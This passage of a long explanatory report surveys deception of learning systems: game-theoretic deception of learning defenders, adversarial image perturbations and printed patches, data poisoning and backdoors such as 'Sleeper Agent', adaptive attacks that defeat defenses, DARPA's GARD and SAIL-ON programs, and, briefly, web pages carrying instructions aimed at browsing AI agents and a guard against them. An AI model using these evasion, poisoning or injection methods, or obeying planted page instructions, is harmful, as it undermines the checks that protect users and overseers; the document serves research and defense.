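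The thesis's own damage scores suggest that this ruse would gain the insurgents little. If the number of attacks is the same each month, the jammers stop every garage opener and every phone gets through, the average damage over the three months is 1.5 divided by 3, or 0.5. That is barely above the 0.463 the insurgents could get against a crew that randomizes. A crew that needed only half a watt for garage openers would also have 29.5 watts left, enough to block Cell Phone 3 as well. Insurgents who could tell which triggers were unjammed would do better to use those from the start.

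Bait makes more sense when it takes the attacker little effort. Stars and Stripes' *Finding the bomb before it finds you* describes an American patrol near Camp Taji in Iraq that found three bombs, though the insurgents had apparently wanted it to find only one. An officer thought the first was a decoy, meant to make the soldiers set up a cordon that might have put them between the other two. The insurgents would have needed to know only how soldiers respond to a bomb, and they would not have had to influence attack statistics.

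An attacker can also gain by misleading a learner without ever dropping the pretense. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who learn what an attacker wants by watching how the attacker responds to different guard schedules. In one example, a single guard protects two targets. A successful attack on target A is worth 3 to the attacker and one on target B is worth 1, while the defender loses 1 in either case. A defender who knows these values guards A three-quarters of the time and loses an average of 1/4 per attack. But if the attacker behaves as though the targets were equally valuable, the defender learns to guard them equally and loses an average of 1/2.

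Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in this kind of game can always get the best result by steering the defender into the strategy that is safest in the worst case. The defender could have computed that strategy without watching the attacker, so it gained nothing by learning. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the work to a wider class of games and shows that the deceiver can always compute an optimal or near-optimal lie.

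Defenders who expect deception can counter it. In the two-target example, the defender can commit in advance to guarding B 49 percent of the time instead of the 50 percent the learned strategy recommends. An attacker who claims to value both targets equally must then attack B to stay consistent with that claim. This earns the attacker about 1/2 per attack, less than the 3/4 available from behaving honestly. The remedy relies on Gan and colleagues' assumption that the attacker never stops pretending. Dayton's insurgents would stop after two months, and a defender who believed them could then lose more than the worst-case strategy would have allowed.

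### Learning from an enemy who reacts

More data reduced the damage in Dayton's simulation, but it may not do so against an opponent who is trying to mislead. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) studied a learner who follows the same rule as the data-driven crew, always playing whatever would have done best against the opponent's past actions. The opponent acts like a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. The researchers measured how much more a deceiver could gain than a player who announces the best mixed strategy and sticks to it.

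In randomly generated games, this bonus was much larger when the game was zero-sum, and in those games it grew with the number of available actions. It also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner kept losing about as much per round however long the record of past play became. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best deceptive sequence, or even getting reliably close to it, is NP-hard, so nobody is likely to have a fast method that works for every game. But a deceiver may not need to get close. In one of their games, simply alternating between two actions brings a steady gain.

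Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, construct a similar trap for a defender who follows past attack frequencies. The attacker varies how many targets it hits each round on a repeating 13-round schedule. This keeps two defensive strategies almost tied in the records, so the defender repeatedly switches between them and picks the wrong one in 5 of every 13 rounds. The defender's regret, its shortfall against the best single strategy in hindsight, grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

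The defender can avoid this by adding randomness to its learning. Chen and colleagues prove that expected regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about 10 times as large, and regret per round falls to about a tenth. The result holds even if the attacker reacts to everything that has happened so far, as long as it can't know the defender's current random choice.

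In the jamming game, a method with this guarantee would combine the advantages of both crews. If the insurgents used only garage door openers, the crew would learn to block them. If the insurgents kept switching among the 15 triggers, average damage would approach 0.463 or less over time, because for any record of past attacks, some setting would have kept damage to that level. The disadvantage is that learning takes many rounds, each of which is a bomb attack.

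Learning also needs feedback, and Dayton's simulated crew sees every attack, including those it blocks. Real attack records leave out most blocked bombs, so they overstate the share of triggers that get through. Chen and colleagues have a version that needs only the combined result of each round, but it would still miss a bomb that nobody knew about.

Acting partly at random does not protect a defender enough if the attacker can follow how it learns. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which the defender of a small computer network used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, without accounting for the attacker. The attacker knew the defender's algorithm and observations, so it could calculate the probability of each of the defender's next moves. The attacker did significantly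 better than the defender, even though the defender chose partly at random.

### A bomb without a radio

All of these methods assume that the defender has a complete list of what the enemy can do. The insurgents in Iraq had an option that Dayton's list leaves out, the command wire. Add it as a sixteenth trigger that uses no radio and does damage 1, the same as a garage opener. (This extension is not in the thesis.)

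With the wire, the insurgents can do damage 1 in every attack, whatever the jammer does. The crew's old mixture of jamming settings still limits the 15 radio triggers to 0.463, so the insurgents can't do better than 1 by mixing in some of those. The value of the game therefore rises from 0.463 to 1. If the crew doesn't know about the wire, it will still calculate 0.463.

The following table compares the sample setting with the mixed strategy against three kinds of enemy.

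| What the insurgents do | Average damage, sample setting | Average damage, mixed strategy | What would help the data-driven crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep drawing from the same mixture | 0.48 | 0.463 | More data |
| Switch to the most harmful open trigger | 1.5 | 0.463 | Randomizing among settings |
| Switch to a trigger that uses no radio | 1 | 1 | Something other than jamming |

The first row is noise. In the second row the adversary adapts, but all of its options are in the model, so the crew can prepare for the switch without knowing when it will come. The third row is novelty in DARPA's sense, because the wire breaks the assumption that every bomb contains a radio receiver.

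A new trigger can matter even if it is not the most damaging of the three. With these numbers, the data-driven crew loses more to a familiar cell phone than to the wire. But if the wire did damage of only 0.4, the value of the game would stay at 0.463, because the insurgents would have no reason to prefer it.

The jammer is still worth having in the third case, since without it the insurgents would use Cell Phone 3 and cause 1.5 in damage. The model also overstates how much the switch helped the insurgents, because it counts only damage and leaves out the added risk to the triggerman. That risk was why American planners wanted insurgents to go back to detonating bombs by wire.

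The crew could not tell from its regret that its list of triggers was incomplete. If the insurgents used only the wire, every setting would have done equally badly, so the crew's regret would be zero while each attack did damage 1. Average damage is a better signal. Against the mixed strategy, no choice among the 15 listed triggers can keep it above 0.463 for long. If it stays near 1 over many attacks, the crew can conclude that some assumption is wrong. The insurgents might have a new trigger or be reading the jammer's settings, and someone would have to examine the bombs to find out.

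## Deceived machine learning and DARPA's GARD program, 2013 to 2024

Nobody could list all the ways to alter a photograph, as Dayton could list the 15 radio triggers that insurgents might use. Even a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white picture has 10,000 brightness values, and an attacker may be able to change any of them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) cites research on adversarial examples from as early as 2013. Bruce Draper, who managed a DARPA program on the problem, described a famous case in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*. Researchers added a little noise to a picture of a panda, and the classifier labeled it a gibbon.

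Draper's program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), ran from 2019 to 2024. DARPA wanted defenses against whole categories of deception because the defenses researchers had built against particular attacks kept failing.

### Why a chosen change does more harm than noise

The change to the panda image looked like noise but was calculated to mislead the classifier. A simple classifier shows how much difference the calculation makes. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, adds the results, and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. One photograph of a truck has a total of 20. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and each pixel may change by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice.

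Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others regardless of their weights, so most of the effects cancel. The total typically moves by about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$$

To lose the truck, the total would have to fall by 20, or twenty standard deviations, which practically never happens. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel that has a weight of +1 and raise every pixel that has a weight of −1. All the effects then add up, and the total falls by

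$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$$

That is five times what the attacker needs. Both changes alter every pixel by the same amount, but the attacker's chosen change has 100 times the effect of the other.

The advantage of a deliberately chosen change over random noise grows with the square root of the number of values in the input. Franceschi (2018) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* for classifiers that add up weighted inputs, provided the weights are random, and found that it also predicted the behavior of modern image networks well. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already extended the theory to more complicated classifiers. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so random noise would have to be nearly 400 times as large as the most effective deliberate change to do the same harm.

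DARPA's solicitation of February 12, 2019, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, excludes research on general robustness to noise because, DARPA wrote, inputs with a negligible probability under most noise models "may be reliably produced by an attacker". So in both GARD and its separate program on novelty that year, DARPA declined to treat an enemy as a source of random error.

### Training against the worst case

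Instead of the average loss on the examples as they are, adversarial training minimizes the average loss on the most damaging version of each example that an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\epsilon} L(h_\theta(\tilde{x}),y)\right]$$

Here *x̃* is the altered input, *d* measures how far it is from the original *x*, *ε* is the largest change allowed, and 𝔼 is an average over the examples. For each example, the computer searches for the permitted change that makes the loss largest. It then adjusts the model's settings *θ* to reduce that loss, and repeats both steps. Dayton's mixed strategy also minimized the damage from the enemy's best choice, but Dayton's computer only had to check 15 triggers. With images, the search is slow and can only be approximate. In *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a single pass through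 a common collection of photographs took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors.

The protection also depends on the choice of *d* and *ε*, which are part of the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change. Many researchers limit how much any single pixel may change. An attacker can exceed that limit by tinting the whole picture or bending it slightly, and a person may still not notice.

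Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well image classifiers perform when the attacker does not keep to the assumed limit. The table gives the percentage of images that each of three classifiers labeled correctly. In the column for five attacks, an image counts as correct only if all five attacks on it fail.

| Training | Unaltered images | Small change to each pixel | Five kinds of attack | Laidlaw and colleagues' new attack |
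|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against small pixel changes | 81.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Against changes people can't see | 72.6 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The classifier in the last row is Laidlaw and colleagues' own remedy. They measured distance by how differently a neural network responds to two images, which agreed well with the judgments of people who compared the images. Training with this measure protected the classifier from kinds of attack that were not used in training. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 16 points, and an attack designed around the new measure still succeeded nearly every time.

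### From altered pixels to printed patches

The early attacks changed a digital image after the camera had taken it. An enemy in the field usually has no access to the camera's data but can change what the camera sees. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) dates the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene, to a 2017 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. The attacker can change that part as much as they like, so a defense against faint changes across the whole image does not protect against patches.

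A patch can also disrupt detection of objects some distance away, because a detector uses an object's surroundings to identify it. Researchers soon made patches that hid stop signs and people from detectors. The main example in DARPA's GARD announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is an altered stop sign that a classifier labeled as a 45 mph speed limit sign. By 2023, other researchers had designed patches against detectors for aerial images.

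Printed patches often work less well than digital ones, and the attacker's knowledge of the detector probably explains much of the gap. The APRICOT dataset contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each meant to make a detector report a particular object, such as a bottle. When Liu and colleagues ran an undefended detector on some of these photographs, the patches succeeded 7.97 percent of the time. Their makers had designed them for other detectors and could not adjust them afterward. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, testers took similar photographs with a green screen in the scene and digitally inserted patches designed for the detector under test. One attack method succeeded 99 percent of the time and another 56 percent.

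Distance also weakens patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches with a phone. The detector's score for finding people rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to nine meters. A drone may be hundreds of meters away, so success at close range is little evidence that a patch would work against one.

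### Corrupting the training data

Dayton's imagined insurgents, who staged bombings to mislead a jammer crew, were attacking the data the crew learned from. The equivalent in machine learning is data poisoning. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) showed that an attacker can make a model misclassify one chosen image without altering that image. The attacker makes nearly invisible changes to a small fraction of the training images and leaves their labels correct. Earlier methods had worked only in simplified settings or had required too much computation for large datasets, but this one worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs.

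Another kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern. Attackers usually put the trigger into the training images, where an inspector might notice it. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues found a way to create the backdoor in a newly trained network without putting the trigger in the training data.

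Poisoning lets an enemy attack a system before it reaches the field, but the enemy must get altered examples into the training data. This is easier when developers collect images automatically from public sources.

### How defenses failed

Two of the earliest defenses against patches tried to recognize them by their appearance. One, local gradient smoothing, blurs areas with sharp changes between neighboring pixels, which patches tend to have. *DetectorGuard* (2021) notes that both defenses were vulnerable to an attacker who knew how they worked. In what researchers call an adaptive attack, such an attacker designs the patch to defeat the defense and the detector together, for instance by making it smoother.

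Liu and colleagues measured the effect on several defenses. The scores below are mean average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100.

| Defense | No attack | Attacker ignores the defense | Attacker targets the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
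| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Local gradient smoothing recovers 20.8 of the 34.6 points lost to the patch, but only 1.5 once the attacker takes the defense into account. A developer who tested it only against existing patches would have thought it worked well. The last defense in the table is Liu and colleagues' own, which GARD funded.

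This is the same countermeasure cycle, except that an attacker with a copy of the defense can work through it on a computer without risking anyone. Draper recalled that as early as 2017, malware makers learned to fool a company's commercial AI-based malware detector and then attacked the company's customers.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA described the field as an arms race in which each new defense prompted attacks that could bypass it. Attackers needed less and less knowledge of their targets, and researchers were becoming pessimistic about catching up. The solicitation singled out adversarial training as promising because it is supposed to work however an attacker produces the permitted changes. But DARPA complained that it protects only against changes in "a predetermined metric", one measure of distance chosen in advance, and Laidlaw and colleagues' results support that complaint.

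DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that hold against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests. It asked researchers to consider attackers with different amounts of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs. In a blind attack, also called a transfer attack, the attacker can do neither and typically designs an input on another model, hoping it will also fool the target. DARPA pointed out that blind attacks defeat any defense that consists of keeping the model secret. An enemy who has captured or copied a drone may have white-box access, while one who has only watched drones fly past is closer to the blind case.

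The program was to last 48 months and test each defense in scenarios, each with its own threat model and limits on the attacker and defender. Every team had to work on still images, plus audio or video. The scenarios would move from a single sensor to several kinds of sensor at once, and every phase would include at least one test with physical objects. DARPA excluded military systems and data because the program was basic research. It also excluded game theory, except for methods that applied directly to GARD's problems.

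DARPA's main score was the share of lost performance that a defense recovers:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

*N* is the system's accuracy without an attack, *P* its accuracy under attack with no defense, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new defense. A perfect defense scores 1. The goals for images were 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. DARPA also compared each new defense with an existing one, and by the end wanted the new defense to recover three times as much accuracy on images as the existing one.

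### Could published attacks stand in for an inventive enemy?

GARD relied "exclusively on published attacks", and the solicitation barred the research teams from developing new ones to advance their work. If there were too few published attacks for a project, the government would negotiate a change.

DARPA gave no reason next to the rule, but the rest of the solicitation suggests some. The agency thought attackers were already ahead, so it may have seen little value in paying for more attacks. GARD's research was also public, so enemies could have used any new attack it produced. A common set of attacks also makes defenses easier to compare. A team that invents both the defense and the attack can make its defense look good by choosing a weak attack, and DARPA warned that one of its secondary measures "can be gamed" in roughly this way.

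The rule was less restrictive than it sounds, because the team that built the test software had to add new attacks as other researchers published them, and could adapt them to the scenarios. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation for that software, lists adaptive attacks in the image and speaker-recognition tests. Liu and colleagues used known techniques to attack their own defense. GARD could therefore represent an enemy who applies a known method to a new target, which describes much of what the insurgents did in Iraq.

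GARD was much less suited to an enemy who invents a new kind of attack. The government chose the attacks before each evaluation and gave the teams ample notice of the scenarios. Laidlaw and colleagues' new attack, which beat even their own classifier nearly every time, shows how much this can matter. Their paper lists GARD's solicitation number among several funding sources, so either other money paid for the work on new attacks or the rule allowed some flexibility.

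A weak attack also inflates the score. Calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures, the DFOM of local gradient smoothing is 0.60 if the attacker ignores the defense and 0.04 if the attacker targets it. Neither number would help predict how a detector would respond to something missing from its training data, such as a Marine under a cardboard box. GARD's tests covered manipulated inputs, but only the kinds that researchers had already described.

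### What the program produced

Segment and Complete is one of GARD's best-documented defenses. A neural network first marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The defense then assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes, and blacks out every such square that nearly matches the marked area. If the marked area is close enough to the actual patch, the blacked-out squares provably cover all of it. The detector then works on the rest of the picture.

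Most of the gain came from training the marking network against patches designed to fool it. This training raised the score under an adaptive attack from 18.7, barely above the undefended 14.4, to 40.5, and filling in the squares brought it to 44.0. The defense also held up reasonably well against circular and rectangular patches, although it assumes patches are square.

On DARPA's measure, this works out as

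$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{44.0-14.4}{49.0-14.4} \approx 0.86$$

This DFOM exceeds DARPA's target of 0.7 for the second phase, when Liu and colleagues published, but falls short of the final target of 0.95. The defense also recovered about seven times as much as adversarial training, which DARPA had suggested as a baseline. These are unofficial calculations from one paper, for one patch size on one dataset. On overhead images with a patch of the same size, the DFOM would be about 0.77.

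GARD's test software, Armory, lets researchers run a defense against a library of attacks. Some scenarios use scenes from a driving simulator in which a green screen marks where an adversarial patch goes, and Armory adjusts the patch to the lighting. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* show that a patch cut an undefended detector's score on simulated overhead images from 0.65 to 0.05, where 1 is perfect. The detector missed 80 percent of objects, up from 29 percent, and reported about 56 nonexistent ones per image.

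Adding a depth sensor helped only a little, even though the attacker had to fool both sensors. The score fell from 0.66 to 0.14, and compressing the images first raised it only to 0.16. The tests used 20 images, and a different attack did far less damage. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, one attack raised the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong from 10 to 27 percent, and a simple defense raised it further, to 36 percent. These defenses were baselines for GARD's teams to beat, so the figures do not measure what the teams achieved.

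In December 2021 DARPA released Armory to the public, together with APRICOT and an expanded version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses. DARPA (2021) also described "test dummies" from Google, which are defenses known to be broken that researchers can use to practice finding faults. Draper compared this openness to cryptography, where specialists publish their methods so that others can try to break them. The release partly made up for the rule, because outsiders were free to invent attacks that GARD's own teams could not.

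By 2023 Draper was describing a "game of cat and mouse" and did not expect any defense to be perfect forever. He hoped developers would share tools so that a new defense could spread quickly after each new attack. He added that theory lagged behind practice. Engineers can estimate how much security a longer encryption key adds, but nobody could make a similar estimate for a defended model.

In 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*). The CDAO, created in 2022, can adapt the tools and pass them on to the rest of the department. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025, because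 the work was ending. Turek did not name any military system that used the defenses or say how well they had met DARPA's goals.

GARD's tools outlasted the program. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes them on its website, and Armory has a successor for general users. Interest in the successor seems modest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed that 18 people had bookmarked it and that it had not been updated for eight months.

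### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defenses against patches, using 13 kinds of attack and 11 detectors. Without a defense, the detectors' average score for finding people was 30.7. The best defense, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, while Segment and Complete reached 60.9. Defenses have clearly improved against attacks that aren't designed to get around them.

Zheng and colleagues found that Segment and Complete was "easily bypassed" by adaptive attacks, although it had lost only one point in its designers' own test. The two tests differed, but the result is a good reason to have outsiders attack a defense. Among the defenses that look for patches, only PAD was largely unaffected. But it took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone, and it tended to mistake people for patches in tests with printed patches.

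PAD's resistance may also be temporary. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to the complexity of PAD's model, which makes an effective attack hard to calculate. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned in 2018 that defenses of this sort can give "a false sense of security", because an attacker may find another way to do the calculation.

More varied training data helped some defenses against patches that were not in the data. Segment and Complete scored 4.2 against one pattern designed to hide a person, and 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on dozens of other patches. Another defense retrained on the same data improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 against that pattern. Collecting more examples of known attacks can therefore protect a system against new ones, but no one can tell in advance how far the protection will extend.

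A certified defense avoids this uncertainty by proving that no patch within certain limits can succeed, whether or not anyone has published it. This is the field's closest thing to an answer to an inventive enemy. However, the proof typically assumes a maximum number and size of patches, so it does not cover an enemy who exceeds them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a single patch, two certified defenses scored about 69 on one detector, compared with 87 for the best uncertified ones. Those tests used an ordinary attack, so they show how much performance is lost in exchange for the guarantee, but not how much the guarantee would help against a better attacker.

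Attackers are also automating their work. *ARMOR++* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that combines attack methods. The system fooled an adversarially trained deepfake detector 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for the strongest older attack.

An attacker can also deceive models that take both images and text by placing written instructions where the models will read them. *WARD* (2026) tests a guard that protects web-browsing AI agents by examining each page's code and a screenshot of it. The guard caught nearly all malicious pages even when attackers added text aimed at the guard itself, and it resisted attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. These results are encouraging, but the guard's designers ran the tests themselves, as Liu and colleagues did with Segment and Complete, and web pages are very different from a drone's view of a battlefield.

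DARPA still regards the problem as open. In 2025 it began a program on operational red teams, and Bastian (2025) presented it to prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. DARPA (2026) lists adversarial robustness among the research priorities of AI Forge, a program meant to involve the leading AI companies in national security work.

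## Why DARPA called it novelty and not noise, 2019 to 2023

GARD's teams defended models against altered inputs. Stickers on a stop sign don't change its meaning, so a good defense keeps the classifier's answer the same. But an enemy can also change what the right answer is, for example by giving a familiar missile launcher a longer range, as in the Navy's simulation.

DARPA announced GARD on February 6, 2019. Eight days later, in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the agency announced SAIL-ON, a program about changes in the world itself. Its manager, Ted Senator, explained the idea with a chess game in which the board suddenly gets larger, rooks start to move like bishops, or the object becomes capturing all the opponent's pawns. People usually notice such changes and adjust. According to DARPA, existing AI systems kept applying their old methods until somebody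 retrained them.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's solicitation of March 15, 2019 defined novelty as "situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Under this definition, whether a change counts as novelty depends on whether it violates one of the system's assumptions, not on how large it is.

DARPA then explained why earlier kinds of AI had failed to handle novelty. Expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, were brittle, and somebody had to keep paying to update the rules. Case-based reasoning was meant to adapt old solutions to new situations, but in practice it retrieved similar cases without adapting them. Transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task for another, takes careful engineering and happens before a system enters service. Deep learning, which trains networks with many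 layers, is highly sensitive to changes in its input that people can't perceive. The Go program AlphaGo Zero and the poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals, practiced on huge numbers of games whose rules never changed.

When self-driving cars meet surprises, their makers retrain them on data from many miles of driving. Senator told DARPA's news service that this would not be practical for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile places, let alone for aircraft and ships. DARPA therefore wanted systems that could adjust while in use, without retraining on a large dataset.

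The solicitation also criticized researchers for often testing their solutions on novelty they had invented themselves, which could hardly surprise them. DARPA therefore planned to have some teams build novelty generators, which are programs that change a game or a task, and other teams build AI systems to cope with the changes. A government team would check the results and try the systems on a military problem. A group that applied for both jobs had to explain how it would avoid giving its own system an advantage.

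DARPA considered the most important challenge for the generator teams to be making changes that the AI systems and their researchers could not easily predict. The agency preferred generators that create unpredictable situations to ones that pick them from a long list.

DARPA wanted separate scores for noticing a change and for responding to it. Testers would track both against the number of examples the system had encountered since the change, such as hands of poker played after sevens became wild. The separation matters because a system can notice a change without responding usefully, or perform well without noticing it. In its solicitation, DARPA allowed systems that need someone to tell them a change has occurred, which an enemy will not do, but it asked teams to reduce that need.

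### A changed rule in Monopoly

One of the generators, GNOME, simulated the board game Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe it in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. DARPA used their simulator to evaluate other teams' game-playing programs, which had to start reacting as soon as the change appeared and could not go offline to retrain.

Ordinary Monopoly already involves plenty of chance, because players roll two dice and draw from 32 cards that help or hurt them. A program can handle this with averages because the odds stay the same from game to game, but GNOME can change those odds by adding dice.

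If a player sees only the total of each roll, a single 13 proves that something has changed, because two dice can't total more than 12. With three dice, 56 of the 216 possible rolls (about 26 percent) total 13 or more, so the chance of seeing at least one in ten rolls is about 95 percent. But a player who has assumed that every roll comes from two dice might treat the 13 as an error and carry on.

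The extra dice also change which strategy is best. Oriental Avenue and Connecticut Avenue are in the same color group, three squares apart. With two dice, a player on the first has a 1 in 18 chance of landing on the second on the next roll. With three dice the chance is 1 in 216, and with four it is zero. Kejriwal and Thomas explain that owning a color group therefore becomes less profitable, and that a program able to adapt would try harder to buy railroads.

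The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In the standard game, a player has to own both Boardwalk and Park Place, which share a color, before building on either. If GNOME recolors Boardwalk alone, each property becomes its own group, and whoever owns one can build on it immediately. If GNOME gives both properties the same new color, nothing important changes, and a program that can't adapt will play as well as before.

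Kejriwal and Thomas call this kind of novelty structural, as opposed to distributional. Statisticians had long studied gradual drift and unusual values in streams of data. A rule change is different because a player may see only a few signs of it, and those signs are separate events rather than a shift in a measured quantity.

### Eight kinds of novelty

DARPA wanted a theory that would apply to any domain. It drafted an initial list of novelty types and invited researchers to correct it. A working group from the program's teams settled on eight levels. The definitions below are paraphrased from *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023). The military examples come from Chadwick and colleagues, whose simulated jet has to destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers.

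| Level | What is new | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no goals | Civilian towns or embassies nearby that the jet must not hit |
| 2. Agents | Things that have goals | Launchers with longer-range missiles |
| 3. Actions | The behavior of another agent | A launcher starts to move around, or becomes a decoy |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A launcher sits closer to a town |
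| 5. Interactions | Behavior that affects several things | A compromised sensor sends the jet false data |
| 6. Rules | Limits that apply to everyone | Nobody may fire in certain zones |
| 7. Goals | What another agent is trying to do | A launcher crew stops guarding the store and hunts the jet |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent causes on purpose | An enemy fighter appears in the middle of the mission |

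SAIL-ON started with objects in its first phase and reached the last three levels in its third phase. The numbers do not rank the levels by difficulty. According to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023), the word "hierarchy" remained for historical reasons, and different groups applied the levels by different standards.

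Among the military examples, the fighter in the last row presumably has a pilot with goals, so it fits the definition of an event poorly. A dummy launcher has no goals, so it could count as a new object, but Chadwick and colleagues put decoys under actions. They acknowledge that some novelties fit more than one level. The list works better as a checklist for testers than as a theory, since it reminds them to vary more than the appearance of objects.

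### Dissimilarity and regret

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), first circulated in 2020, offered a more exact theory. It distinguishes between the world, the sensor data, and the AI system's interpretation of that data. Something can be new in one of these and familiar in another.

The first ingredient is dissimilarity, a number that measures how different two situations are for the purposes of a task. A situation *w̌* is a world novelty if it differs by more than some threshold *δ* from everything in the system's past:

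$$\min_{w \in E_t} D(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

*E* contains every state of the world the system has been through up to time *t*, whether or not the system remembers it, and *D* is the dissimilarity. The minimum picks out the most similar past situation. Observation novelty has the same form but compares sensor data. Agent novelty occurs when the system can't match the data to any of its categories, or assigns it to a category reserved for new things.

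The second ingredient is regret, which measures how much worse the system did than it could have done:

$$R = \ell(w, a) - \ell(w, a^*)$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss and *a* is the action the system took. In world regret, *a\** is the best action given complete knowledge of the world, while in observation regret it is the best action given only the sensor data the system had.

Boult and colleagues use a simple simulation to show that a novel change can increase dissimilarity without increasing regret. A program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. When they changed the strength of the push, the program's predictions became less accurate, but over a wide range of strengths it balanced the pole as well as before. They also added a steady sideways force, which made both its predictions and its performance worse, so this was the only one of the two novel changes the program needed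 to learn about.

Their framework names the ways the world, the sensors and the system can differ. The transmission error in the table is their example, and the others apply the framework to military cases.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | The world and the sensor data are new, and the system flags it | A planner flags a launcher of a type it has never met |
| Imperceptible | The world is new, but the sensor data are not | A decoy gives off exactly the signals of a real launcher |
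| Ignored | The world or the sensor data are new, but the system does not flag it | A detector labels a walking fir tree as a tree |
| Faux | The world is not new, but the sensor data are, or the system flags it | A transmission error garbles the image of a familiar scene |

Boult and colleagues define two more kinds of novelty in terms of regret. A managed novelty has little effect on the system's performance. A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly. Chadwick and colleagues cite this theory but use "nuisance" more loosely, for a change that is technically new but hardly matters. Boult and colleagues would call such a change managed.

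The two meanings of "nuisance" lead to opposite conclusions about a perfect decoy. Suppose a system fires a missile at one. The observation regret is zero because anyone with the same sensor data would have fired too, but the world regret is high because the missile is gone. In the strict sense this decoy is a nuisance, although it does real harm. Boult and colleagues advise testers to avoid nuisance novelties or at least account for them in the scores. Testers who avoid them would leave out the most convincing decoys.

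Molineaux and colleagues object to defining novelty by what a system has experienced, because two systems with different pasts can then never face the same novelty. They define it as a difference between two environments, which lets testers put every system through the same change and compare them more fairly. But the experience-based definition is closer to military surprise, which Wirtz said exists in the mind of the victim.

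### Where decoys and hidden launchers fall

In this theory, a launcher under good camouflage netting is like a perfect decoy. The novelty is imperceptible because the sensors show only an ordinary field. A system can't react directly to something that leaves no trace in its data. It needs a different sensor, or it has to make the object reveal itself, for example by flying a cheap drone past to see whether anyone shoots.

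The Marine behind the fir tree was much less well hidden. The camera recorded a tree moving toward it, presumably unlike anything in the six days of training data, but the detector assigned what it received to a familiar category. Boult and colleagues state that a system which matches an input to the wrong category has not registered any novelty. Better software could in principle have caught the tree, but not a launcher that has no effect on the sensor.

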